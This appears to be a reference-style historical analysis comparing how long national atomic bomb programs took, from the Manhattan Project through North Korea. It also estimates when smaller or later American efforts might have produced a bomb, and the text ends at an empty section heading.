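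Britain chose plutonium for its first bomb and built only one kind of plant to make it, while the United States and the Soviet Union had each built several kinds. The first reactor, at Windscale on the northwest coast of England, started in October 1950, and workers there produced the first plutonium metal in the spring of 1952. Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

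The build time was 69 months, against 48 for the Soviet Union. Nearly all of the difference had arisen by the time the reactors were running and the plutonium separated. The British reactor took 45 months from the decision, or about 11 months longer than the Soviet one, and another year and a half went by before there was any plutonium metal. The test then followed within about half a year. It looks as if the British designers were more or less ready and waiting for material, as one would expect in a program with less money for plants. (They knew the American design well, so this isn't a pure effect of the budget.)

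### France, December 1954 to February 1960

Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorized a weapons program on 26 December 1954, and a bureau to develop the bomb was created two days later. France tested its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. France used plutonium, as Britain and the Soviet Union had.

Some of the plants were already under way in 1954. The first reactor at Marcoule, in the south of France, started up in January 1956, only about a year after the decision, and the plant that separated its plutonium opened in 1958. This makes both the starting date and the cost of the French program hard to determine. The atomic energy commission was also working on nuclear power, so the cost of the bomb depends on how much of the reactors' cost one assigns to it.

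France took five years to get from Mendès France's decision to a test, even though several prime ministers in that time tried to set the decision aside, according to Hymans. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 book on why some bomb programs work better than others, he uses the case to show that a program can be quick without steady support from the top. The case might also show that the commission could use its civil budget to keep going while politicians argued.

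R Documentation ties the French commitment to the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States refused to support France. Counting from the crisis, France took at most a little more than three years to build a bomb, about as long as the United States took. But I would not call this a crash program, because France's first reactor was running before the crisis began.

### China, January 1955 to October 1964

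Mao Zedong and other Chinese leaders decided to build a bomb at a meeting on 15 January 1955, and China tested one nine years and nine months later, on 16 October 1964. Jo and Gartzke date the meeting to 15 January 1956, which looks like a one-year error. R Documentation uses April 1955, when the Taiwan crisis that had prompted the decision was ending. Neither date changes the result by more than a year.

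China was the only one of the four to use uranium-235 in its first bomb. Its gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou produced the first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, nine years after the decision, and the test followed nine months later. As in Britain, producing fissile material took most of the time.

The Soviet Union had agreed to help China but withdrew its offer of a sample bomb in 1959 and its advisers in 1960. China was also very poor, and Mao's campaigns disrupted everything from farming to universities. According to Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the program still finished three years ahead of its original target.

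Hymans follows the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai in giving much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the program. Nie chose people for their expertise rather than their political loyalty, which was unusual in Mao's China, and liked to say that as a manager he was the experts' servant. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would have failed. A three-year delay would have pushed the program into the Cultural Revolution, when the government sent many scientists to work on farms. The Cultural Revolution disrupted China's nuclear submarine project in this way.

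In a review of Hymans's book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) said China took about five years to build a bomb. That figure is right only if counted from around 1959, when Soviet help was ending.

### Five smaller or later programs

**India** had a great advantage over the others because it already had separated plutonium when it began. Its prime minister authorized work on a nuclear explosive in late 1964, and his successor cancelled it in 1966. Some of the scientists carried on without permission until she authorized the work again in 1972. India tested a device in May 1974, nine and a half years after the first authorization but only about two years after the second.

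The two-year figure roughly shows how long the remaining work on a bomb takes for a country that already has its material. It leaves out the unauthorized work, so India actually needed longer, but a country in more of a hurry could have worked faster. Jo and Gartzke don't count India as a nuclear power until 1988, when it had weapon components ready for quick assembly.

**Israel** has the least certain dates. Jo and Gartzke start the program in 1955, based on what they call circumstantial evidence, and think Israel had its components ready to assemble in 1966. Another estimate they cite puts the first device in 1967. Hymans starts in 1958, around when construction of the Dimona reactor began, but gives a build time of 15 years. R Documentation counts 30 years, from the end of Israel's first war in 1949 to a mysterious flash over the South Atlantic in 1979. Eight or nine years, from 1958 to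 1966 or 1967, seems the most reasonable estimate.

**South Africa** was the fastest of the later programs. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, its mining minister approved research on a nuclear explosive in March 1971, and construction of a pilot enrichment plant began the same year. A small team worked on the device at a propulsion laboratory because the atomic energy board lacked the facilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* explains that sources differ on whether the research became a weapons program in 1973 or 1974.

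The end date is slightly uncertain as well. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones* dates the completion of the first "bomb package" to 1977, while Jo and Gartzke put the first weapon in 1979. Using the 1979 date, the program took five years if counted from 1974 and eight if counted from 1971. The eight-year figure is the better guide to how long the whole program took, because the enrichment plant was the slow part.

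**Pakistan's** bomb program began in January 1972, when Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a gathering of scientists that he wanted a bomb, although substantial funding seems to have come only later. Jo and Gartzke count Pakistan as a nuclear power from 1987, when the head of its enrichment program strongly hinted that it had a bomb. Hymans counts it from about 1990. Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998. It therefore took 15 to 18 years to build a usable device and 26 to test one.

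**North Korea** asked the Soviet Union for help with a bomb in 1963, and China in 1964 and 1974, but both refused. It seems to have begun a serious program of its own between 1980 and 1982. It formally gave the program up in 1994 under an agreement with the United States but kept working on uranium enrichment. Its first test, in 2006, came about 26 years after the start. Hymans considers that test a failure and measures to the next one, in 2009, which gives about 29 years.

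| Program | Commitment to a bomb | First explosion or usable device | Build time | Fissile material | Other datings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January to December 1942 | July 1945 | 2½ to 3½ years | Plutonium | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Plutonium | 6½ years from February 1943 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5¾ years | Plutonium | 11 years from October 1941 |
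| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years | Plutonium | About 3 years from Suez, 7½ from the 1952 reactor plan |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9¾ years | Uranium | 8¾ years from January 1956 |
| Israel | About 1958 | 1966 or 1967 | 8 to 9 years | Plutonium | 11, 15 or 30 years |
| India | Late 1964 | May 1974 | 9½ years | Plutonium | 2 years from 1972 |
| Pakistan | January 1972 | 1987 to 1990 | 15 to 18 years | Uranium | 26 years to first test |
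| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | 5 years | Uranium | 8 years from 1971 |
| North Korea | About 1980 | 2006 | About 26 years | Plutonium | 24 to 29 years |

By the main dates in this table, no other country has matched the American time. This counts against a 2009 claim by the weapons experts Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, quoted by Hymans, that any well-industrialized country with the will and the money could get a bomb in less than three years. They may be right about a country such as Germany or Japan, but no such country has tried since the war.

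### Whether later programs really were slower

Hymans found that later bomb programs took longer than earlier ones, even though later countries could learn from earlier ones and much of the science had become public. He counted 17 dedicated programs, measuring each from the decision to pursue a bomb until the first successful test, the first working weapons, or the government gave up. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, in about 17 years on average, and Libya had spent 33 years without getting a bomb.

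Hymans admits that these data are "hardly unimpeachable", and the later average does rest on just three programs, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. Without North Korea it would be 11 or 12. Still, the pattern survives a change of dates. Using Jo and Gartzke's starting years for the same ten countries, and their dates of possession for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, the averages come to about eight years before 1970 and sixteen after. (This counts India's test of 1974 and North Korea's of 2006.)

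So the slowdown is probably real, but the kinds of countries trying to build a bomb also changed. The first four were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had some of the best physicists and largest industries in the world. Most of the countries that tried after 1970 had neither. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb quickly by then had decided they didn't want one. The average time to build a bomb could therefore have risen without the task becoming harder.

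Hymans's evidence on the choice of route is more convincing. Some experts believe that enriching uranium is harder than making plutonium, so countries that choose uranium should take longer. After the United States, six countries succeeded first with plutonium and three with uranium. The uranium group includes China and Pakistan, which were among the poorest countries to get a bomb, but also South Africa, whose program is the only one begun after 1970 that Hymans regards as truly efficient. The choice of route therefore doesn't seem to explain much about how long programs took.

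Reactor experience doesn't explain much either. The first three countries had almost none and finished quickly, while most of those that started after 1970 had run a research reactor for years.

### Money and priority

The United States and the Soviet Union had the fastest programs and spent with the least restraint. Both built several kinds of plant at once, started construction before the designs were complete, and took whatever labor and materials they needed. Britain and France had much smaller programs and took five to six years. This roughly fits the time-cost trade-off, which predicts that a country that spends far less will finish a couple of years later rather than decades later.

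The priority a government gives the bomb seems to matter more than the country's wealth. The Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States and had just fought an enormous war, yet its program took only six months longer than the American one took from Roosevelt's authorization. By the early 1950s, the Soviet program was receiving up to 4 percent of all investment by Soviet ministries. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Holloway wrote that the Soviet system had proved "able to mobilize resources on a massive scale" for a top-priority project.

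Money seems to buy very little below a certain level of competence. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Just after invading Kuwait in 1990, it tried to make a single bomb within months from reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, but again made almost no progress. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, claimed that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power, and Hymans reasonably treats Iraq as a counterexample.

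He also finds that the countries that succeeded had, on average, considerably lower incomes per person when they started than the countries that failed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Iraq and Libya had oil money, which raises income per person without providing chemical engineers or precision machine shops. Jo and Gartzke measured the capacity to build a bomb more directly, by checking for things like metalworking, nitric acid production, electricity and nuclear engineers. A country that has to buy all of these abroad may get much less for its money, and Iraq did depend heavily on unreliable foreign suppliers.

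### Management

Hymans thinks management explains the difference. In his account, scientists and engineers work well when they control their own work and leaders respect their judgment. Countries with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to give them that freedom. A single ruler who can interfere in everything usually does, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes. Iraq's scientists began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed their country's half-built reactor in 1981, but a long series of distrustful and domineering decisions by their leaders wore it down.

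The theory fits India, which had inherited a fairly independent civil service, and Yugoslavia, where the Carnegie Endowment blames poor organization and the loss of scientists to the West. China is harder to explain because, by Hymans's own description, it had the wrong institutions and succeeded because Nie protected his experts from those institutions. That may well be true, but it is easy to credit a manager after a program succeeds, and the same theory would have explained a Chinese failure just as well.

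I think the Soviet program is the harder case for the view that scientists need to be left alone. Hymans includes it among the programs whose technical staff had real autonomy. But Artemov describes a program that treated late or faulty deliveries as sabotage. When one factory supplied a bad valve for a vacuum pump, its managers went on trial. A former plant manager quoted by Bukharin said the security rules "bordered on insanity" and sometimes endangered the workers.

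Perhaps both accounts are right about different people. Beria seems to have left most of the physics to Kurchatov and his colleagues while terrifying the people at the factories that supplied them. Artemov himself credits a mixture of pressure, generous rewards and competition between rival teams. The Soviet program was the second-fastest in history without giving its staff much professional freedom, so good management must include more than autonomy.

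### Outside obstruction

Foreign governments have tried to slow bomb programs from the beginning. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord, partly to keep it from others. The United States then cut off nuclear assistance to Britain, and the Soviet Union did the same to China. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all got a bomb anyway, in four to ten years.

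Obstruction became more organized after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Hymans doubts that this obstruction caused the slowdown, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence did not discover Iraq's large secret program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Later programs were also struggling well before 1991.

That is a good argument about inspections, but it doesn't cover everything that foreign governments did. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection, and Taiwan dismantled its plutonium separation facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure. Hymans leaves Taiwan out of his 17 programs but counts South Korea as a failure. The United States had removed part of South Korea's reason for wanting a bomb, so that failure is weak evidence of how well the South Koreans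 could have built one.

*Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 article that drew on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements, argues that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) accepts that civil nuclear programs increase a country's technical ability, but adds that they make a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more costly for the country. Pakistan or North Korea could therefore have had better technology than Britain had in 1947 and still have needed much longer to build a bomb.

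These later programs are poor guides to what a smaller American budget would have done. The United States would still have had its own universities, chemical companies and engineers, and no foreign power could have inspected it or cut off its supplies. Pakistan took 15 years and North Korea 26 mostly because of problems that the Americans did not have. The British and French programs are much better comparisons, since both countries had capable scientists and industry but far less money than the Manhattan Project.

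## Estimating how long a smaller first effort would have needed

Britain took nearly six years to build its first atomic bomb and France took about five, but a poorly funded American program would not necessarily have taken as long. Britain and France started with knowledge that the Manhattan Project had produced, and they faced shortages that the Americans had mostly escaped. To estimate the American time from theirs, we have to add the time they saved by having that knowledge and subtract the time they lost to shortages, and nobody has measured either very well.

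### What later countries didn't have to find out

Wartime governments had to decide how much to spend on a bomb without knowing its price, and any that spent too little got nothing. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. Hiroshima removed that risk in August 1945 by proving that a bomb was possible. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Beria and Kurchatov had asked Stalin in May 1945 for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Three months later Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's first priority.

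This knowledge saved time mostly before full commitment, so it does little to explain short build times. It did let later planners stop worrying that a whole route might fail. American planners still had that worry in December 1942, when they thought plutonium might not explode at all.

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped many countries but gave the Soviet Union fairly little new information, since Soviet spies had already reported much of it. The exception was a sentence accidentally included in the first printing. It mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of neutron-absorbing fission products that had temporarily shut down the first Hanford reactor. The government cut the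 sentence from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission.

Espionage is the only head start with several estimates of the time it saved. Most concern Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British and passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the time.
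- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.
- Holloway believes that stolen secrets as a whole saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

These estimates agree fairly well, though Dean was speaking decades before anyone in the West could read the Soviet records. The date of the first Soviet enriched uranium gives a rough check on the upper figure. Holloway said that the Soviet Union would have used a simple uranium bomb first if it had had the material, but its plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If Soviet designers had failed to make a plutonium bomb without Fuchs's help, they would have had to wait at least until then, about two years after their actual test. But they were good physicists and might well have managed sooner. Soviet scientists later pointed out that the stolen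 material left them many questions to solve.

The Soviet Union also took people and materials from Germany. About 200 Germans went to work there, and one of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal. Soviet troops also found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year. Holloway applies that estimate to the small experimental reactor, which came before the plutonium-producing one, so the uranium may have brought the bomb forward by less than a year.

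Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos probably saved Britain a lot of design work but less time, because the test had to wait for plutonium. If the designers had needed an extra year, they could have spent most of it working while builders finished the reactors. Knowing which kinds of reactor and chemical plant worked probably saved more time.

China got Soviet help until 1960, for roughly the first half of its program. The help gave Chinese engineers a start on plants they had no experience of building, but China had to finish the work alone, and the sudden loss of the advisers must have caused delays that offset some of the time they had saved. The net time saved is hard to estimate, and China was in any case too poor to be a good comparison for the United States.

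### What held them back

The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country. In August 1945 the Soviet government also didn't know where it would get its uranium. The US had used rich ore from the Belgian Congo, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany were found only in 1946.

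Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date, and the schedule slipped again, to August 1949. The bomb was therefore about two years late by the Soviet government's own plan, although it seemed very early to Americans. Holloway thinks Kurchatov had been too optimistic, so shortages and damage delayed the bomb by at most those two years. That is about the same as the upper estimate of the time Fuchs saved. On these figures, the advantages and handicaps of the Soviet program could roughly have cancelled out.

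Britain and France built their bombs in peacetime, when a program had to compete for money, labor and materials that a wartime program could take. American planners in 1942 worried a great deal about having to compete for resources. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, told the government's top policy group that without the highest priorities it was "absolutely impossible to predict" when production would begin. He added that the delays might make it pointless to continue for the purposes of the war.

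### What the planners of 1941 and 1942 expected

The people who planned the first bomb were badly wrong about the cost and nearly right about the date.

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee expected a plant making about a kilogram of uranium-235 a day to cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. Industrial firms advised the committee that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The American plants at Oak Ridge cost $1.2 billion. Figures from Popp and colleagues imply that those plants made about 1.2 kilograms a day in the last months of 1945, so the US paid about 60 times the British estimate for roughly the planned output. A kilogram a day also made fewer bombs than the three a month the committee had expected, because the Hiroshima bomb used about six times as much uranium as the British design.

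In November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a bomb would take three or four years "if all possible effort is spent on the program". It expected a separation plant to cost between $50 million and $100 million and everything else about $30 million. The first bomb took three years and eight months, but the program cost at least 14 times the forecast.

Forecasts made during 1942 moved in both directions. That March, Bush (1942), in *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*, reported that a bomb seemed to need less material than he had thought, and that he expected to choose the best methods and start production plants by the summer. The contracts attached to his letter came to only $2.6 million. By December the estimated size of a bomb had grown from a range of 5 to 10 kilograms to a range of 15 to 25, and the planners were still unable to choose a method. They now expected to spend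 about $400 million, and gave these odds for making one bomb a month:

- an extremely small chance of starting before June 1944
- a somewhat better chance of starting before January 1945
- a good chance of starting by the middle of 1945.

The New Mexico test came two weeks after the end of that last period.

| Forecast | Expected cost | Actual cost | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
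| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | $20 million for the separation plant | $1.2 billion | End of 1943 | August 1945 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | $80 million to $130 million in total | $1.8 billion | November 1944 to November 1945 | July 1945 |
| Bush, December 1942 | $400 million in total | $1.8 billion | Probably by mid-1945 | July 1945 |
| Bush, December 1942, plutonium plant only | $100 million | $390 million | – | – |
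| Bush, December 1942, gaseous diffusion plant only | $150 million | About $500 million | – | – |

The British committee allowed 29 months, close to the 31 months between Roosevelt's approval of the plants and the Hiroshima bomb. Its date looks like the one bad miss because it assumed an immediate start, and the work didn't start immediately.

The project's managers kept to their deadline by spending more whenever something went wrong. If Congress had held them to the $400 million they asked for in 1942, they could have paid for the Hanford plutonium plant and almost nothing else, and the date would have slipped. The good forecasts of the date depended on the overspending, so they don't show that the date was easy to predict or that a program limited to its original budget would have finished in 1945.

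By the last months, much less was uncertain. In April 1945, Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, promised the Secretary of War the first uranium bomb by about 1 August, which was accurate. He also reported that scientific difficulties had ended his hope of having a plutonium bomb ready in late spring. He expected to test one in early July and have others ready to drop from late August, but they were ready a couple of weeks sooner.

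### What American analysts expected of the Soviet Union

American intelligence made worse forecasts even though it had the finished Manhattan Project to work from. In 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), their forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they studied the question further. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb before 1953. British intelligence was closer, forecasting January 1951.

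American analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb after the Soviets had already tested one. The National Security Archive found that they repeated the estimate three days before President Truman announced the test.

The main cause was uranium. Analysts relied on prewar geology, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little. They had better evidence. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium was for making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough for about 60 tons. The analysts saw these figures but decided the geology must be right.

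Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as their timetable, since it left out everything the Soviet Union had learned from spies, published reports and German scientists. This seems only partly fair. In June 1947 the analysts supposed that the Soviet Union had just started a small reactor like Fermi's in Chicago. The United States had taken 31 months to get from Fermi's reactor to the New Mexico test, so they worked out that at the same pace the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950. The Soviet Union had in fact started its experimental reactor in December 1946, and it tested its first bomb 32 months later. The American timetable was almost exactly right, but the analysts started it six months late. They went badly wrong when they lengthened it to allow for the uranium shortage.

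Americans were surprised partly because they were wrong about when the Soviet Union had begun atomic research. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that a RAND study found Soviet atomic research went on during most of the war. But Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had at most about a thousand people in early 1945, including support staff.

### Scaling the Manhattan Project down to Germany

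In February 2026 Popp and colleagues published the most direct attempt to work out whether a poorer country could have built the first bomb. They asked whether Germany could have done it during the war, using costs, workforces and times from two real projects, the Manhattan Project and the German program to build the V-2 rocket. The V-2 program shows how much the German economy could spare for one new weapon.

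The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars, and the V-2 program cost about two billion marks. A dollar was worth 2.5 marks in 1940, and the American economy was about 2.3 times as large as the German one, so the two programs placed a similar burden on their economies. The V-2 program used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers, about a third of whom died. Popp and colleagues take the V-2 program as the upper limit for a German bomb project.

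They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. Oak Ridge alone cost $1.2 billion, which they describe as three times the equivalent cost of the V-2. That looks like a slip, because at their exchange rate it comes to 3 billion marks, or one and a half times the cost of the V-2. The same rate does produce their figure for Hanford, about half the cost of the V-2. But their conclusion doesn't depend on cost. Thermal diffusion had failed in German experiments by the autumn of 1941, and the German centrifuge never got beyond the experimental stage. The American plants were also so large that Allied bombers could hardly have missed copies of them.

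Their answer for plutonium is much more hesitant. A few bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun a determined program by about the middle of 1940. German scientists learned that June, from an American journal, that reactors ought to produce a new element suitable for a bomb. To change the course of the war, Germany would have needed its bombs by the Allied landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest, which left about four years. The plutonium share of the Manhattan Project was very roughly $450 million to $800 million, or between 1.1 and 2 billion marks, which Germany could just about have paid by giving up the V-2.

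As Popp and colleagues say, this assumes the best possible course of events, with no major delays. Germany would have had to build its reactors and chemical plants underground. It had no working cyclotron, the machine American scientists had used to make their first plutonium. Unlike Frisch and Peierls in Britain, none of its physicists had worked out how a bomb would function.

German graphite was too impure for a reactor, so the Germans depended on heavy water from Norway. Even the improved process there reached only 180 kilograms a month. At that rate, it would have taken 35 months to make the roughly 6,300 kilograms used in the first American heavy-water reactor. That reactor was far too small to supply plutonium for bombs, so Germany would have needed several new heavy-water plants almost at once. Popp and colleagues conclude that success was "not totally impossible but very unlikely".

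They also conclude that Germany never started a bomb program. Its nuclear project spent about 10 million marks on research, and nobody asked its scientists for a bomb. Germany is therefore not an example of a cheap bomb program that proved too slow.

The study makes it more plausible that a program could have built a bomb using plutonium alone, at well under half the cost of the Manhattan Project. But its timetable comes from the Manhattan Project, so it isn't separate evidence about how long such a program would have taken.

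### Three smaller programs

The dates below are this reference's own estimates. Each is a date of full commitment plus the build time of the most similar real program, adjusted for head starts and handicaps. The low and high figures are a reasonable range, not firm limits.

Suppose Roosevelt had approved only the plutonium plant in December 1942 and given it the same priority. The best match is the plutonium half of the real project, which took just under 31 months. The low estimate uses that time unchanged, so the first test still comes in July 1945. Dropping the uranium plants would have freed workers and engineers, but Groves did not expect enough plutonium for a test until early July, and the bomb's designers were only just ready by then.

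The high estimate adds a year for bad luck, about the spread of dates the planners gave in December 1942, which puts the test in July 1946. These estimates depend almost entirely on implosion working. If it had failed completely, the government would have had to start building uranium plants in mid-1944, when the trouble with plutonium became clear. At the speed of the real project, it would have had a uranium bomb in early 1947.

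**An effort of Britain's postwar size** would also begin in December 1942, but with the money and priority that Britain gave its bomb after the war. Britain took 69 months from its decision to make a bomb, or 82 months from its approval of the first plutonium-producing reactor.

The British figures then need two corrections. The first is for everything Britain learned from the Americans, which a first program would have lacked. The estimates for Fuchs, six months to two years, are the only figures available for a comparable transfer of knowledge, so the low case adds six months and the high case two years. The low figure may be closer, because a program that had to wait years for its plutonium would have had plenty of time to solve implosion. The second correction is for American industry, which was larger and more capable than British industry. The low case subtracts a year, about how much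 longer the British reactor took than the Soviet one, and the high case subtracts nothing.

Low: 69 + 6 − 12 = 63 months, or March 1948

High: 82 + 24 = 106 months, or October 1951.

In one scenario, there is no world war, and full commitment comes only after a reactor has run. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, an essay mostly about nuclear power, argues that without the war nobody would have spent heavily on fission. Scientists would instead have built a few research reactors over a period of years, and military uses would have followed, according to the essay. It gives no dates for a bomb, and any dates are very uncertain.

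Fermi's reactor of December 1942 contained about 350 tons of graphite and more than 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide. Bush's March 1942 list of contracts included $650,000 for uranium metal alone. A peacetime university could not easily have raised that much money, but a foundation or a government science agency might have within several years. In the low case, the first reactor is running at the end of 1945, and in the high case at the end of 1950.

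A government would then have had to decide to build a bomb. Roosevelt approved his plants less than four weeks after Fermi's reactor ran, but he was at war and the project was already under way. The low case allows one year for the decision and the high case five. For construction, the low case uses the Soviet time of four years, assuming that the Soviet Union's head starts and handicaps cancelled out. The high case uses Britain's 69 months plus two years, because a first effort would have lacked Britain's head start. The first explosion comes at the end of 1950 in the low case and in September 1963 in the high case.

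| Scenario | Full commitment | Build time after corrections | First explosion | Delay after July 1945 | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium alone | December 1942 | 31 to 43 months | July 1945 to July 1946 | None to 1 year | Whether implosion works on time |
| Britain's postwar effort | December 1942 | 63 to 106 months | March 1948 to October 1951 | 2⅔ to 6¼ years | How much Britain gained from its head start |
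| No world war | December 1946 to December 1955 | 48 to 93 months | December 1950 to September 1963 | 5½ to 18 years | When a government commits |

For a program of British size, the low and high estimates are 43 months apart. The head start accounts for 18 of those months, the choice of starting point for Britain for 13, and American industry for 12. None of these would move the bomb back to 1945. Even if the program had started in January 1942, when Roosevelt first authorized a plan for the weapon, the low estimate would be the spring of 1947.

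Without a war, when a government commits to building a bomb matters more than how fast it builds, and accounts for nine of the nearly thirteen years between the two estimates. If the government in the high case had waited one year after its first reactor instead of five, it would have had a bomb in 1959 on the same budget.

A smaller program might also have stopped before it finished. An effort of British size would have had nothing to show when the war ended, and a new Congress could have cancelled it. The MAUD Committee thought the work would be worth finishing even after the war, because no country would risk being without such a weapon. Bush's report of December 1942 made a similar point about plants that could produce both power and plutonium. Those are good reasons to expect that the work would have continued, perhaps after a gap that would push every date in the second scenario later.

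The first two scenarios also assume the American commitment of 1942, which Wellerstein thinks was far from certain. In early 1941 the American uranium committee had concluded that bombs were possible but unlikely to come soon. American officials took the MAUD Committee's results seriously only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist visiting from Britain, pressed them to. Wellerstein thinks that without this push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945. Each month of delay in making the commitment would have delayed the bomb by about a month, whatever the budget.

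## Working out who would have had the bomb first

Britain understood the atomic bomb better than any other country in 1940 and 1941, but it first tested one seven years after the United States did. Its scientific lead began to disappear within months of the Americans taking the idea seriously. Resources mattered more than a scientific lead in deciding who came first, though someone still had to persuade a government to use them.

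### How Britain lost its lead

According to Ord, American scientists overlooked the workable kind of uranium bomb, which uses fast neutrons, for about two years, until British scientists told them about it. In September 1941 Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff accepted the MAUD Committee's advice to proceed at the highest priority. Brown points out in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first country to decide to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had first reacted to the MAUD report by asking whether the work should continue at all.

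In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested that Britain and the United States coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and then said only that he was considering it. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb, counts this response among Churchill's graver mistakes. His science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could dictate terms to everyone else, and didn't want the Americans to have that power. But when British scientists visited the United States in early 1942, they found the Americans already ahead. By June, when Churchill proposed to pool everything on equal terms, Roosevelt had lost interest.

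Britain couldn't build the plants at home either. By Brown's account, a year after the MAUD report it still lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot separation plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called British research "a dwindling asset". Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had carried the MAUD results to the United States, already thought the industrial work had to move across the Atlantic.

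Graham Farmelo looks to Churchill's handling of scientific advice to explain why Britain did not have the bomb first, according to *Churchill's Bomb*, Physics Today's review of his book. Britain probably failed to get an equal partnership because Churchill was slow to act. But better advice would not have supplied the steel, and the plants would probably have been built in North America even under an equal partnership.

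A lead in ideas is also hard to keep. The plants took years to build, but the physicist Ernest Lawrence, whom Wellerstein quotes, wrote just after the war that Americans would have discovered fission within a few weeks if the Germans had kept it secret.

### What the Americans gained

The first American test came only 30 days before the war ended. If it had come a few months later, the United States might have had no chance to use the bomb in the war. That depends on how long Japan would have fought on without it, which people still dispute.

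The United States was then the only nuclear power for 49 months, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. This monopoly did not let it dictate terms as Cherwell had imagined. After the war it offered to scrap its arsenal once an international agency controlled uranium mining and other dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union resisted the plan even though it had no bomb.

The arsenal was tiny at first. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the Soviet figure for 1950 is an outside estimate.

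| Year | American bombs | Total American yield | Average yield per bomb | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 kt | 20 kt | None |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 kt | 20 kt | None |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 kt | 25 kt | First test in August |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 kt | 32 kt | About 5 |

Between 1945 and 1950 the total yield of the American arsenal rose almost 240-fold. The number of bombs rose 150-fold and the average yield only 1.6-fold, so nearly all of the growth came from making more bombs. How many could be made depended on how much the government was willing to spend on plants, uranium and workers.

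Owning the wartime plants did not ensure a high rate of bomb production. Hanford's three reactors, running steadily at their rated power, could have supplied plutonium for about 32 bombs a year, but the United States built only seven in 1946 and four in 1947. In April 1947 it probably had the parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Designs that needed less material probably helped production rise to 43 bombs in 1948 and 264 in 1950.

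Total destructive power rose much more gradually than explosive power per mass. By the Strategic Bombing Survey's estimates, the United States would have needed about 26 atomic bombs to match the conventional bombs it dropped on Japan in July 1945. It had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A poorer program could have made a first bomb just as powerful for its weight but still taken many more years to threaten that much damage.

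### How one program set off another

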